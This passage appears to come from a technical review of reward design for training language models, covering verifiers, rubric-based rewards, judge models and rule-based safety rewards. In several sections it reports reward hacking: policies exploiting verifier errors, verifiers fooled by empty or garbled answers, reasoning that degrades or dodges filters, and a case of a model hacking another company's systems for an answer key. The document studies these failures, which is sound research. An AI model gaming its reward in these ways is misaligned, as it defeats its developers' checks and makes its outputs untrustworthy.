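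The strict reward still seems to have helped. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 to score procedures out of 100 with a rubric covering the reaction, purification, conditions and safety. Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 72.3 to 78.2.

They also tested the judge by altering reference procedures. Harmless changes, such as replacing a chemical's name with a synonym, left the score at 90.5. The score fell to 39.1 when they replaced a key ingredient with a nonsensical one, and to 39.7 when they swapped two critical steps. The judge can detect gross errors, but the test doesn't show whether it would detect a slightly wrong temperature.

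### Encoding the law

Some expert knowledge already consists of written rules. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose training a model to translate statutes into code in a formal language, with a small checking program, called a kernel, supplying the reward. Their design combines existing tools with parts that nobody has yet tested together.

| Component | Status in April 2026 |
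|---|---|
| Catala, a programming language for statutes | Exists, and has exposed an error in the software that calculates French family benefits |
| Translating statutes into Catala with a language model | Tested on French tax law, where 88.8% of GPT-4.1's code had valid syntax |
| A solver that looks for inputs that break a rule | Exists |
| An extended language with obligations, permissions and dates | Proposed |
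| A kernel that checks programs in that language | Proposed |
| Reinforcement learning on the kernel's verdicts | Proposed, with no results |

Catala suits statutes because it can express a general rule with exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If none applies and the rule's condition holds, it returns the general result. If two apply, the program reports a conflict, which may reveal an ambiguity in the statute.

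Calculating German deadlines, the simplest of Heydari and Leowald's examples, takes only arithmetic once the facts are known. Suppose a letter arrives on 31 January and starts a one-month period. The day of arrival doesn't count, and February has no 31st, so the period ends on the last day of February. If that is a Sunday, the deadline moves to Monday.

The kernel would first check that the program is well formed, for instance that it never adds a date to a sum of money. It would then test general constraints, such as "the deadline is never before the event", by using the solver to search for an input that violates each one. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the constraint holds in every case. A program would receive full reward if it was well formed and passed a set of test cases, partial reward if it was well formed but failed the later checks, and nothing otherwise. If no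 program in a GRPO group passes the tests, training therefore favours those that are well formed but wrong.

Heydari and Leowald call the reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense" because a deterministic kernel cannot reward an output that it cannot certify. But they acknowledge a "specification gap", since the kernel certifies only that a result follows from the encoded rule, which may not match the law.

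Their own summary of the German code illustrates this. It puts the end of a period on the day corresponding to the day before the trigger, but under the code this is true only of periods that begin on a named date. A one-month period triggered by an event on 10 January therefore ends on 10 February. A program that followed the summary literally would give 9 February, which still satisfies the constraint that the deadline is never before the event. The proposal also includes test cases from legal commentaries. These would probably catch the error, so much of the protection would come from the lawyers who choose the cases.

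Much of law also depends on judgement. The US Supreme Court's *Lopez* test for whether an activity substantially affects interstate commerce has five factors, including whether the activity is economic. The kernel could check that an analysis addresses all five in the right order and without contradiction. A language model would still decide what each factor implies, so a complete but badly judged analysis could pass. Heydari and Leowald expect less of law to depend on judgement as courts settle more cases, because a later court often has to follow an earlier answer.

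### Correct answers that rules reject

Mathematics is the best place to measure how often checking programs go wrong, since most answers are clearly right or wrong. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used programs that compare a model's answer with a known correct answer. They had GPT-4o label 8,000 responses to problems from four training sets. On a sample of 1,000, its labels agreed closely with human ones (kappa = 0.93).

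On answers from a strong reasoning model, the programs' precision was above 99%, so an accepted answer was almost certainly correct. Their average recall was only 86%, meaning they rejected about one correct answer in seven, and it fell to 78% on the hardest of the four sets. The programs had trouble with equivalent expressions and with units, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". On general science questions, one program accepted only 47% of correct answers.

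Programs reject correct answers more often as policies improve, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers can take more forms. Rejecting a correct answer also does the most harm on hard problems, where few responses are correct. If only one of four responses is correct and the program rejects it, all four get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them.

A language model can recognise that two expressions are equivalent, so Huang and colleagues had one recheck only the answers that the program had rejected. They used this hybrid verifier to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, first with an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model doing the rechecking, then with a version that they had fine-tuned to verify answers. The precision and recall below are for the answers that the program had rejected.

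| Verifier used in training | Second model's precision | Second model's recall | Policy's average score on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | – | – | 55.0 |
| Program, then off-the-shelf model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Program, then fine-tuned model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

The fine-tuned model was the better verifier by both measures but produced the weaker policy. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuned verifiers could be more vulnerable to reward hacking, despite being more accurate on ordinary answers. They compared the rewards during training with GPT-4o's verdicts. This comparison can reveal a policy that earns increasing reward without solving more problems. The scores in the table come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show any later decline.

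Huang and colleagues fooled many of these models by replacing the answer with empty characters or garbled text. Every verifier that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict was easy to deceive. Verifiers that gave a verdict directly were notably more robust, and a policy trained with one of them showed no hacking.

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is a poor guide to how it will perform in training. The models that wrote those responses were not rewarded for exploiting the verifier's errors, whereas training pushes the model toward responses that the verifier wrongly accepts.

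### Judge models and single criteria

Most expert criteria have no known answer that a program could compare with the reply. A judge model can assess them, and its task is easier when the question is narrow. In the peanut-allergy conversation from HealthBench, the judge can check whether the reply advises using an adrenaline injector just by reading it, because the physician who wrote the criterion has already supplied the medical knowledge. Anyone can then check the verdict against the text. Giving the reply a mark out of ten would also require working out what an emergency physician would want, deciding how much each point matters and turning the result into a number.

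Some criteria remain matters of opinion, and physicians can disagree about whether a response meets them. When they do, a judge model has no single human standard to match.

Many rubrics mix criteria that a program can check with criteria that need a judge model. Yu and colleagues therefore propose Robust Rubric Rewards, a method that chooses a verifier for each criterion separately. They developed it for questions about images, such as those that involve reading a chart or counting objects.

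If a criterion has a definite answer, such as 3:40 for the time on a clock, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. If the criterion needs interpretation, the same language model judges the response and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Programs checked about 61% of the criteria in the test data.

Yu and colleagues also limit what the model is given. The extractor isn't given the correct answer, because it might copy that answer instead of reporting what the response contains. Neither the extractor nor the judge is given the image, because it might work out the answer itself and credit the response for it. Rubric writers are also barred from disguising a judgement as a program check by having the model decide whether "the man is wearing a red hat" is correct and then having a program confirm that it answered "yes".

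To test these precautions, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 defective responses. Some reasoned about the question but never gave a final answer, some were wrong but plausible, and some were deliberate attacks on the verifier.

| Setting | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Wrongly accepted: no final answer | Wrongly accepted: wrong but plausible | Wrongly accepted: deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
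| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| No checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Correct answer visible to the extractor | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changes from row to row, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown the benefit of the precautions. The precautions reduce the errors that a policy could exploit but leave many. Under deliberate attack, the full method wrongly accepted 21.4% of the criteria that went to a program and 13.7% of those that went to the judge. The program makes an exact comparison, but a language model chooses what the program compares, and the attacks can work on that model.

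The 95% figure measures agreement on single criteria with labels voted on by several leading models, not by people. These rubrics had about three criteria each, and the model graded every criterion correctly in 87.3% of responses. PRBench rubrics average roughly 18 criteria. If a judge graded each criterion correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would grade a whole response without error only about 40% of the time.

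Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three data sets and tested it on 15 benchmarks. The method modestly improved the model's average score, by 0.8 to 1.7 points over a reward that checked only the final answer. The comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's effect, because the new reward also used more criteria and combined them differently.

Before training, the judge model handled only 71.7% of criteria correctly. It often failed because it chose the wrong kind of check or program. Training it to imitate the leading models' verdicts raised its accuracy to 94.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 95.0%.

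### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A check on the final answer can be perfectly accurate and still reward bad reasoning. Suppose a policy simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. It gets 1/4, which is correct, so the response earns the reward and training reinforces the crossing-out along with the rest of the response. The same step turns 16/62 into 1/2, which is wrong.

Multiple-choice questions make this more likely, because a policy that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning it writes first. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) describes a more extreme case where a model hacks into another company's systems to get the answer key. A verifier that compares only answers gives that model the same reward as one that solved the problem.

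Reasoning that the reward ignores can deteriorate during training, as it did with ether0. As accuracy rose, the policy's written reasoning began to include made-up chemicals, nonsensical formatting, and characters from other alphabets. The decline was greatest on the tasks of converting a molecule's systematic name into its structure, editing solubility, and retrosynthesis.

Narayanan and colleagues had a judge model label the reasoning "great", "alright" or "bad", and removed the bad examples from the data for the next stage of training. This raised accuracy by a few percentage points, and human reviewers preferred the resulting reasoning. But after the judge filtered out Arabic characters, the policy began using Cyrillic ones, so the team added a program that detects other alphabets. The team had also instructed the judge not to assess the accuracy of scientific claims, so the chemistry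 in the reasoning still went unchecked.

QFANG's correction of the flawed patent contains a small mismatch of this kind. Its reasoning specifies 1.2 units of the reactive ingredient per unit of starting material, but the amounts in its procedure give a ratio of 1.1. The reward compares the procedure with the patent and does not check the reasoning, so nothing in training discouraged the inconsistency.

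Rewards can score the reasoning as well as the answer, but each way of doing so has a drawback. A proof checker accepts an answer only if every step follows from the previous ones, so the whole argument must be in a formal language. Comparing each step with a reference, as QFANG's reward does for procedures, penalises valid alternatives. A judge model can apply criteria such as "rules out a heart attack before suggesting indigestion" to ordinary written reasoning, and can accept different routes to the answer. But training then rewards the policy for writing whatever reasoning the judge scores highly, even if the policy reached the answer some other way.

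## Weighting the criteria and combining them into one score

After the verifier has judged every criterion, GRPO still needs one number for each response. Most rubric methods use a weighted sum:

r = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the criterion is true of the response and 0 if not. Faults have negative weights. Suppose the positive weights add up to 20. A response that earns 14 of those points but contains a fault with a weight of −4 scores (14 − 4)/20 = 0.5. If faults push the total below zero, the reward is 0.

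*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) used a version of this formula to train models on medicine and science. A language model wrote the criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers set the weights at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", and gave points for avoiding them. Under GRPO, this has almost the same effect as a penalty, because replacing a penalty with points for avoidance shifts and rescales the rewards for a prompt, and neither change affects GRPO's advantages.

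For the same reason, a criterion that every response in the group meets has no effect on a weighted sum's advantages, whatever its weight. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group.

### How minor criteria can outweigh a critical one

A weighted sum lets a response make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. Suppose a user reports crushing chest pain. The rubric has one critical criterion worth 3, "tells the user to call an ambulance now", and six minor ones worth 1 each, such as explaining what angina is. Response A meets the critical criterion and two minor ones, so it scores 5/9. Response B meets all six minor criteria but never mentions an ambulance. It scores 6/9, so training favours B.

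Raising the critical weight above 4 would put A ahead. But to ensure that no response without the ambulance advice beats one with it, the critical weight has to exceed the combined weight of all the minor criteria. That combined weight is 6 here, but it could be 25 or more in a rubric with 30 criteria.

Another solution is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Suppose the critical criterion forms a group with the two minor ones that A meets, and the other four form two pairs. A earns the first group's full weight and still scores 5/9. B fails the first group and earns credit only for the two pairs, so its score falls to 4/9.

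The result depends on which criteria are grouped together. If the critical criterion shared a group with two minor ones that A misses, A would fail that group too and score at most 2/9, while B would still score 4/9.

### A clinical test of the weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how training on a weighted sum of criteria affects medical advice. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions, each with about 30 criteria. They ran each main experiment three times and used no KL penalty unless they were testing one.

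They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge model. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the checklists used in training. Appropriateness is the score on the benchmark's physician-consensus criteria, which were not used in training. These criteria test whether the response makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

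Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the experiment with the smaller model, appropriateness on a sample of 300 prompts had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after the first 50 of 300 training steps.

The trained policy's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

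The researchers tested several explanations other than the weighted sum.

| 4-billion-parameter model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |

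Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. This doesn't fully rule out length as a cause, because the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing or penalising some unhelpful ones didn't help either. A strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the policy close to the untrained model.

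The choice of judge doesn't explain the fall either. GPT-5.6-luna, a model from another family, gave lower scores overall, but its scores also fell sharply, from 33.7 to 14.4. When the two judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 66% of the medical pairs it decided, and the other in 94%.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) found a related imbalance in rubrics from the same collection, where most of the weight is on criteria for what a response should include. Training on coverage raised the share of these criteria that responses met by 15.0 percentage points, but lowered the share they met of criteria for what to leave out by 3.2 points. A reward designed for precision nearly matched the gain on what to include and raised the share met on what to leave out by 5.7 points.

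### Rewarding groups of criteria

The rate at which a reward pays for each criterion helps explain the fall in appropriateness. Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy meets criterion i. Under a weighted sum with only positive weights, the expected reward rises with pᵢ at a constant rate:

wᵢ / (total weight)

The rate is the same whether the criterion takes clinical judgement or just a stock phrase, so the policy can gain most easily from the stock phrases. If the criteria are in groups, and the policy meets each one independently of the others, the rate becomes

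(weight of the group / total weight) × (product of pⱼ for the other criteria in the group)

In the chest-pain example, the first group has 5 of the 9 points. If the policy meets its two minor criteria 90% of the time but the critical one only 10% of the time, the rate for the critical criterion is 5/9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the rate for each minor one is 5/9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.05. The critical criterion's rate is now nine times that of a minor one in its group, compared with three times under the weighted sum.

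*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies this idea in a method called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause. The clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the response fail the group regardless of what else it contains. The judge model then gives one verdict per group.

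The researchers checked the incentives before training any policy. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
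| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its key advice, mention one extra item and score higher than before. Adding correct material that no criterion required raised the score even more, by 22.7 points. ProRubric penalised the needless test, but deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points, not much more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

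Training results improved under several ways of combining the criteria.

| Reward for the 4-billion-parameter model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with four levels of credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
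| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the original list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the weighted sum caused part of the loss. Strict pass-or-fail groups don't seem essential, since partial credit and a single overall score worked about as well. None of these methods scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

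ProRubric's appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. One reason is that groups can still make up for one another. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups:

- recognising a possible emergency (weight 59)
- explaining possible causes (118)
- describing the likely examination and tests (36)
- communicating clearly (20)

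A response that fails the emergency group but passes the other three earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%.

Adding material also still raises the reward, and ProRubric's answers averaged about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. A mild KL penalty helped here. With a coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum.

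Appropriateness also improved when the researchers kept the weighted sum but added one criterion for whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the user. It rose to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping, so the original rubrics' omissions also contributed to the problem. Adding a similar criterion to ProRubric raised its score to 43.1.

The scores come from a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than from physicians. Its verdicts matched physicians' labels nearly as well as other physicians' verdicts did (0.62 against 0.65 on balanced F1, an accuracy measure), but the gap was wider on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in about two-thirds of the decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

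The problem also varies by field. On four general criteria, weighted-sum training lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric did slightly worse than the weighted sum on a test of research questions, where a good answer has to cover many methods or findings.

### One verdict on the whole list

Gunjal and colleagues also tested the overall score that did well in the clinical experiment. To produce this score, the judge model reads all the criteria with their importance labels, then rates the response from 1 to 10. This method performed best overall. They described fixed weights as easier to interpret but potentially brittle.

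A judge that reads the whole response can penalise a problem that no criterion mentions. In the clinical editing test, recommending a needless high-risk test lowered the overall score by 4.5 points but barely changed the weighted sum.

A single overall rating doesn't show which criterion lowered the score, so an expert can't check the separate verdicts. The judge also decides how to apply the importance labels, and its task is harder than checking one criterion at a time. In science, where criteria often require a full derivation, the overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with ProRubric's average of 7.5.

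*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found that a single rating was noisy, and that adding up yes-or-no verdicts produced steadier learning and better results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. A single rating may therefore be better suited to advice that has to work as a whole than to questions with several definite requirements.

### Prerequisites and vetoes

A developer can keep the weighted sum but make some criteria mandatory. Yu and colleagues' method for questions about images sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more. Repetition loops and mixed languages also set the reward to zero. *CARE* (2026) uses a similar veto for criteria designed to block reward hacking. In the chest-pain example, a veto would give response B zero and leave A's score at 5/9.

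With vetoes, a single judge error can reject a good response. Suppose a rubric has three essential criteria and the judge is right about each one 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will wrongly reject about 14% of the responses that meet all three. Also, if every response in a group fails an essential criterion, they all score zero, and the policy can't learn from the differences between them.

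Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a softer rule called GEAR. A language model first identifies which criteria depend on others. For instance, a response should get little credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the response gives medical advice. GEAR then reduces a criterion's score when its prerequisite probably fails:

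adjusted score = own score × ( p + (1 − p) × λ )

Here p is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies at all. If a criterion has several prerequisites, GEAR multiplies by the bracketed term for each one.

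Suppose a response scores 0.9 for using evidence but only 0.3 for factual accuracy, a strong prerequisite. Its adjusted score for evidence is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. A plain sum would use the full 0.9, and a strict rule would use 0.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule, three times each, and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
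|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict prerequisites | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict rule did worse than using no prerequisites, probably because it threw away valid credit when the judge was uncertain. On the medical benchmark, randomly rearranging the prerequisite links also lowered Qwen's score, to slightly below the weighted sum's.

Wording the criteria more clearly can achieve much of the same effect. When Lv and colleagues wrote the conditions into the criteria and used a plain weighted sum, the two models' average rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of GEAR's gain. A developer could try this first, since it needs no new formula.

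These benchmarks mostly measure rubric coverage, and in the clinical experiment coverage rose even as appropriateness fell. Better evidence that GEAR improves responses comes from a blind comparison, where people preferred its responses to those produced using the weighted sum in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. However, they judged how well the responses fitted the rubric, not whether the facts were correct.

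### Written weights and actual influence

A criterion's written weight doesn't fully determine its influence. Some judges give a score that reflects their confidence instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that with such scores, a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average score for responses that meet it and its average score for responses that don't.

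Suppose a judge's scores for the criterion "mentions an ambulance" average 0.95 for responses that meet it and 0.05 for those that don't. For "conveys appropriate urgency", which is harder to judge, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. The gaps are 0.9 and 0.2, so the first criterion has 4.5 times as much influence on the combined score even if both have the same weight.

Trying to correct this by rescaling the scores so that every gap is equal made the rankings worse. Fan and colleagues used known correct labels to measure how often the reward put a whole group of responses in the right order. On one data set, rescaling lowered this from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two responses worked better.

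Fine adjustments to the weights often make little difference. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared one fixed set of weights with weights that a judge model chose for each task. Safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with the fixed weights, and usefulness scores differed by no more than about a point.

Developers can also fit weights to data, as OpenAI did in its rule-based rewards for safety. Yazdani and colleagues replace the points total with a statistical estimate of quality. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They treat the response as the student and the criteria as the test questions.

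Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. The model assumes that a response of quality z meets the criterion with probability

P = Φ( a(z − b) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. At z = b, the probability is 50%. The method starts from the assumption that most responses have a quality near zero, then finds the value of z that best explains all the verdicts. That value is the reward.

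Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all have a discrimination of 1, and quality has a starting variance of 1. A response that meets only the easiest criterion gets an estimated quality of −0.34, and one that meets only the hardest gets −0.25. An equally weighted points total would give both responses 1/3. A response that misses only the hardest criterion gets an estimated quality of 0.34, and one that misses only the easiest gets 0.25, because failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of low quality than failing a hard one.

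A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the question and criterion, and its predictions update as the policy improves. The experts still write the criteria, but the weights they assign no longer affect the reward. This could be a problem for safety, because if good and poor responses are equally likely to include a vital drug warning, the criterion for that warning will have low discrimination and little influence.

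The method also assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which is doubtful when a rubric requires both completeness and brevity.

Yazdani and colleagues compared this reward with a weighted sum on four sets of tasks. With Qwen3.5-4B, the policy trained on this reward met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, so the evidence that this reward produces better responses is weak.

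The savings are clearer, since the method can skip all but the most informative criteria. With Qwen3.5-4B, judging half the criteria gave results within 0.1 points of a weighted sum that used them all, and it shortened training steps by about a quarter on the medical and science tasks. The resulting policies also wrote shorter responses than those trained on the weighted sum.

### Graded and all-or-nothing rewards

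The simplest way to stop minor criteria from making up for a critical one is to give a reward only if the response meets every criterion. But GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. If each response succeeds with probability p and the group has G responses, the chance of this is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

With a 10% success rate, all eight responses in a group fail about 43% of the time. Long rubrics make this more likely. A policy that meets each of 30 criteria 90% of the time, independently, would meet all of them about 4% of the time, and all eight responses would then fail in about 71% of groups.

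A graded reward can distinguish between responses that all fall short. Bansal, Amer and colleagues tested this at the investment company Vanguard in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find better documents. The motivation was financial search, but the experiment used Natural Questions, a public set of general questions with known answers.

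Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into four criteria, and a judge model scores each one 0, 1 or 2.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps the purpose of the question | 0.35 |
| Keeps important names and other details | 0.25 |
| Makes the question more specific | 0.25 |
| Produces a clean, well-formed search query | 0.15 |

The final reward combined this rubric score with a graded score for the search results, which was higher when documents containing the answer appeared near the top. Programs lowered the search score if a rewrite dropped words from the original question or was badly formed.

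| Reward | Groups with differing rewards | Answer in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Hit or miss | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Search score in a few bands | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Graded search score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search score and expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The graded search score gave GRPO a learning signal in far more groups, but the resulting policy did no better than leaving the question unchanged. Results improved only when the expert rubric was added to the reward. Giving the rubric 15%, 30% or 45% of the reward made little difference, with all results between 73.6% and 74.0%.

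Bansal and colleagues report a gain of up to 6 points over the hit-or-miss reward. That baseline makes the gain look larger, because the hit-or-miss policy did worse than no rewriting at all. The gain over the original questions was 2.1 points. Two judge models not used in training also scored the final answers slightly higher when the reward included the rubric.

All-or-nothing rewards did better than partial credit in *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trained models to follow complex instructions. Rewarding only responses that met every criterion gave a score of 58.1, rewarding the share of criteria met gave 53.6, and an equal mix of the two gave 55.7. The benchmark also emphasised meeting every criterion, so the all-or-nothing reward matched the test. This kind of reward also suits tasks where a partly correct response has little value, provided the policy sometimes succeeds completely.

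Complete success was less common in the clinical experiment. When all the criteria were in a single pass-or-fail group, the rewards were identical within about two-thirds of the sampled groups of responses. The resulting policy matched the one trained with several groups of criteria on appropriateness but scored 1.5 points lower on coverage.

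## Adding hand-written rules to a learned reward model

A developer can keep a learned reward model and add a second score based on written rules. The rules cover behaviour the developer can specify exactly, so the learned model is used for qualities that are hard to define, such as general helpfulness.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used this approach to teach chatbots to handle unsafe requests. A detailed safety policy had been hard to convey through human comparisons. For example, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting such a preference often means relabelling old data or collecting new data.

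### From a safety policy to a reward

The method starts from a written policy that says which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond to each type. The example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigns every request one of three types of response:

- **Hard refusal**, for example when a user asks for malware. The ideal response is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help, with nothing added.
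- **Soft refusal**, for example when a user asks for a method of suicide. The ideal response acknowledges the user's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help, but gives no method.
- **Compliance**, for example when a user wants a text about a crime summarised. The ideal response is a complete answer.

Mu and colleagues broke this policy down into 21 yes-or-no propositions, such as "contains a short apology" and "uses judgmental language". Rules determine how the propositions count for each type of response. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but undesirable in a hard one.

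The rules also sort responses into five classes: ideal, acceptable with style flaws, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. If a user asks for malware, "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request" is ideal. A refusal that calls the request reprehensible is unacceptable, even though it reveals nothing dangerous.

A language model acts as the grader, answering yes or no to a prompt that contains the relevant policy, some worked examples and one proposition. The reward uses the probability that the grader assigns to "yes", so a doubtful case counts for less than a clear one. Multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescaling, gives a probability for each of the five classes. A hard refusal has 20 of these probabilities as features, 15 for propositions and five for classes.

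The total reward is

R(x, y) = r_help(x, y) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(x, y)

Here r_help is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, φᵢ is a feature, and wᵢ is its weight. OpenAI trained the policy on this total with PPO.

### Fitting the weights

The weights on the rules have to be large enough that the right response gets the higher total score even when the helpfulness model scores the wrong one higher. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the policy should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The rules determined the order of the four responses, so nobody had to rank them by hand.

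The fitting procedure then minimises a hinge loss, which for each pair of responses is

max( 0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better) )

The loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. In a made-up example with only two features, the weights are −3 for judgmental language and −6 for disallowed content.

| Response to a request for malware | Helpfulness score | Probability: judgmental | Probability: disallowed | Rule score | Total |
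|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Refusal that calls the request reprehensible | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −2.76 | −2.26 |
| Working malware | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.98 | −6.03 | −4.03 |

The helpfulness model alone ranks the malware highest, and the loss for the pair of first and third responses is 1 + 2.0 − 0.0 = 3. Adding the rule score puts the responses in the right order, with each scoring more than 1 point above the next, so the loss for every pair is zero.

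Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few of them, and about 300 prompts for each type of response were enough. The weights are specific to one helpfulness model, so a developer who replaces that model should fit them again.

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. They gave the ideal class 1 point, faults of style 1/3, unacceptable and illogical responses −1/3, and disallowed content −1. With these weights, the short refusal and the malware in the example above would tie at about 1 point each. A second version multiplied all the weights by ten. The table shows results for a medium-sized policy. F1 is the harmonic mean of the percentage of responses free of unsafe content and the percentage of safe requests that the policy did not refuse.

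| Weights | Hard refusals in the ideal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 2.9% | 93.1 |
| Set by hand, multiplied by ten | 67.5% | 92.9 |
| Fitted | 76.7% | 94.1 |

The differences in F1 are about the size of the measurement error, but the effect on style is much clearer. With the smaller hand-set weights, an ideal refusal earns only 2/3 of a point more than one with a stylistic fault, and the helpfulness model could easily cancel that difference by scoring a wordier refusal higher.

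### How good the grader has to be

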